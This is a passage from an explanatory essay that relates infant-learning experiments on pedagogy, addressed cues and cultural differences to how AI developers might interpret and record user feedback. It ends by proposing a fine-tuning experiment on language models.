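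Whether addressed infants really learn something different matters more to designers than where the readiness came from. The attention account doesn't easily explain the results of Egyed and colleagues. Infants whom the adult hadn't addressed still gave that adult the right object, so they must have noticed the reactions. Paying more attention would have taught the addressed infants more about what the adult liked, but it isn't clear why it would lead them to offer the same object to a stranger. The experiment is worth repeating with much larger groups, especially since large replications have overturned other well-known findings about infants. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* describes one in which 567 babies in 37 laboratories showed no preference for a character who helped over one who hindered, contrary to a famous result from 2007.

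Most of these experiments also took place in countries where adults often teach small children directly. *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes* cites evidence that infants in different cultures are sensitive to communicative signals, but children may not rely on those signals equally everywhere. Correa-Chávez and Rogoff (2009) had an adult show one child how to make a toy while a sibling waited nearby. Among the waiting siblings, Guatemalan Mayan children whose families followed traditional practices watched more closely than European American children, and later needed less help to make the toy themselves. A theory that children gain general knowledge mainly when adults address them may therefore describe children in some communities better than in others.

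### How teaching can narrow exploration

Trust in a teacher can also lead children to miss things. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions, including a tube that squeaked. For some children, an adult who claimed to know the toy said, "Watch this!" and demonstrated the squeak. For others, the adult seemed to discover the squeak by accident, or broke off the lesson to do something else. Children who got the full lesson played almost entirely with the squeaker and found fewer of the toy's other functions.

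Their behaviour makes sense if a teacher shows everything worth knowing. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy has other functions or that it has none. If a knowledgeable teacher would demonstrate another function 80% of the time, a lesson that covers only the squeak lowers the probability of other functions to:

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

An accidental discovery leaves the probability at 0.5, because someone who has just stumbled on the squeak would not know about any other functions. An interrupted lesson is also weak evidence that there are no others, since the teacher might have been about to show more.

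In a second experiment, children explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing the same lesson given to an adult. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children assume other children know about as much as they do, so they can learn from what a teacher leaves out when teaching another child. When the learner is an adult, the teacher may leave out the other functions because the adult already knows about them.

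An assistant that treated users as thorough teachers would make the same mistake. If a user corrects only the greeting in an email, the assistant could conclude that the rest was perfect. That might be reasonable for a professional editor, but many users fix one annoying thing and move on. Milli and Dragan's robots had a similar weakness when they treated people who were only doing a task as teachers.

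### Cues that AI developers could record

The developmental studies suggest that the words of a remark, or the expression on a face, are only part of the signal. Developers could also record whom the person was addressing, what they were looking at, whether an action was deliberate, and how well their earlier feedback matched the quality of the work. A household robot could store where its owner was looking when they said "good". An email app could note that a user immediately undid an edit, which suggests the edit was accidental, or that the user was talking to a colleague when the microphone picked up "too long".

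When an adult addresses an infant, the infant assumes that the adult's reaction applies to other people too, but developers shouldn't assume this about users' reactions. The assumption is sensible for infants because adults who address them are often teaching something general. Users who address an assistant mostly want a task done. "Make it formal" is plainly addressed to the assistant, yet it may apply to a single email. Developers can therefore use whether a user is addressing the assistant to help identify feedback, but it is a poor guide to whether other users would agree.

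The questions about rules are easier to adapt for raters. A developer could ask whether an answer would still be bad if the company had no rule against it, or if a different user had asked for it. An email that deceives a client would be wrong in either case, while a breach of the house style is wrong only at that company, and a friendly tone is up to the user. The raters' answers would help show how widely each preference applies, even when all three are recorded as "A over B". Raters from different cultures may disagree about which category applies, so recording their reasons would also help.

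None of this shows that an AI trained on text sorts remarks as children do. Infants learn from faces, voices and shared activity over months, and they have their own reasons to care what adults think. A language model learns from a vast amount of writing, including descriptions of how people interpret one another. It may learn to sort remarks as children do through a different process, or do so only in situations that resemble its training data.

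Direct tests of AI systems have covered only parts of the problem. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested models with controlled experiments from cognitive science in which some sources had a reason to mislead. The models discounted biased sources much as people do. They did this less well with realistic online advertisements, where other details distracted them, but improved when the prompt drew attention to the source's intentions and incentives. The PairPref tests of remembered preferences found a similar gap between recognizing a good reply and writing one.

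Gopnik extends the comparison in an opinion column, *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*. She argues that parents and other caregivers already solve a version of the alignment problem, because they raise independent beings who share many of their values but can also revise them. The column offers no data on AI, and her proposal depends on children's abilities as much as on the care they receive. For example, a parent can say "we don't do that here" and rely on the child to work out whether "here" means the library or everywhere.

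No one seems to have published a test that repeats the experiment by Egyed and colleagues on a language model, though one would be easy to write. Researchers could describe a woman who grimaces at a cup of tea, either by herself or after catching a visitor's eye, and ask the model which tea to offer someone else. But a correct answer would only show that the model can predict how people interpret such scenes. To find out how training on the two reactions differs in effect, researchers would have to fine-tune one copy of the model on each and measure how far each copy generalizes the dislike of that tea to other users.
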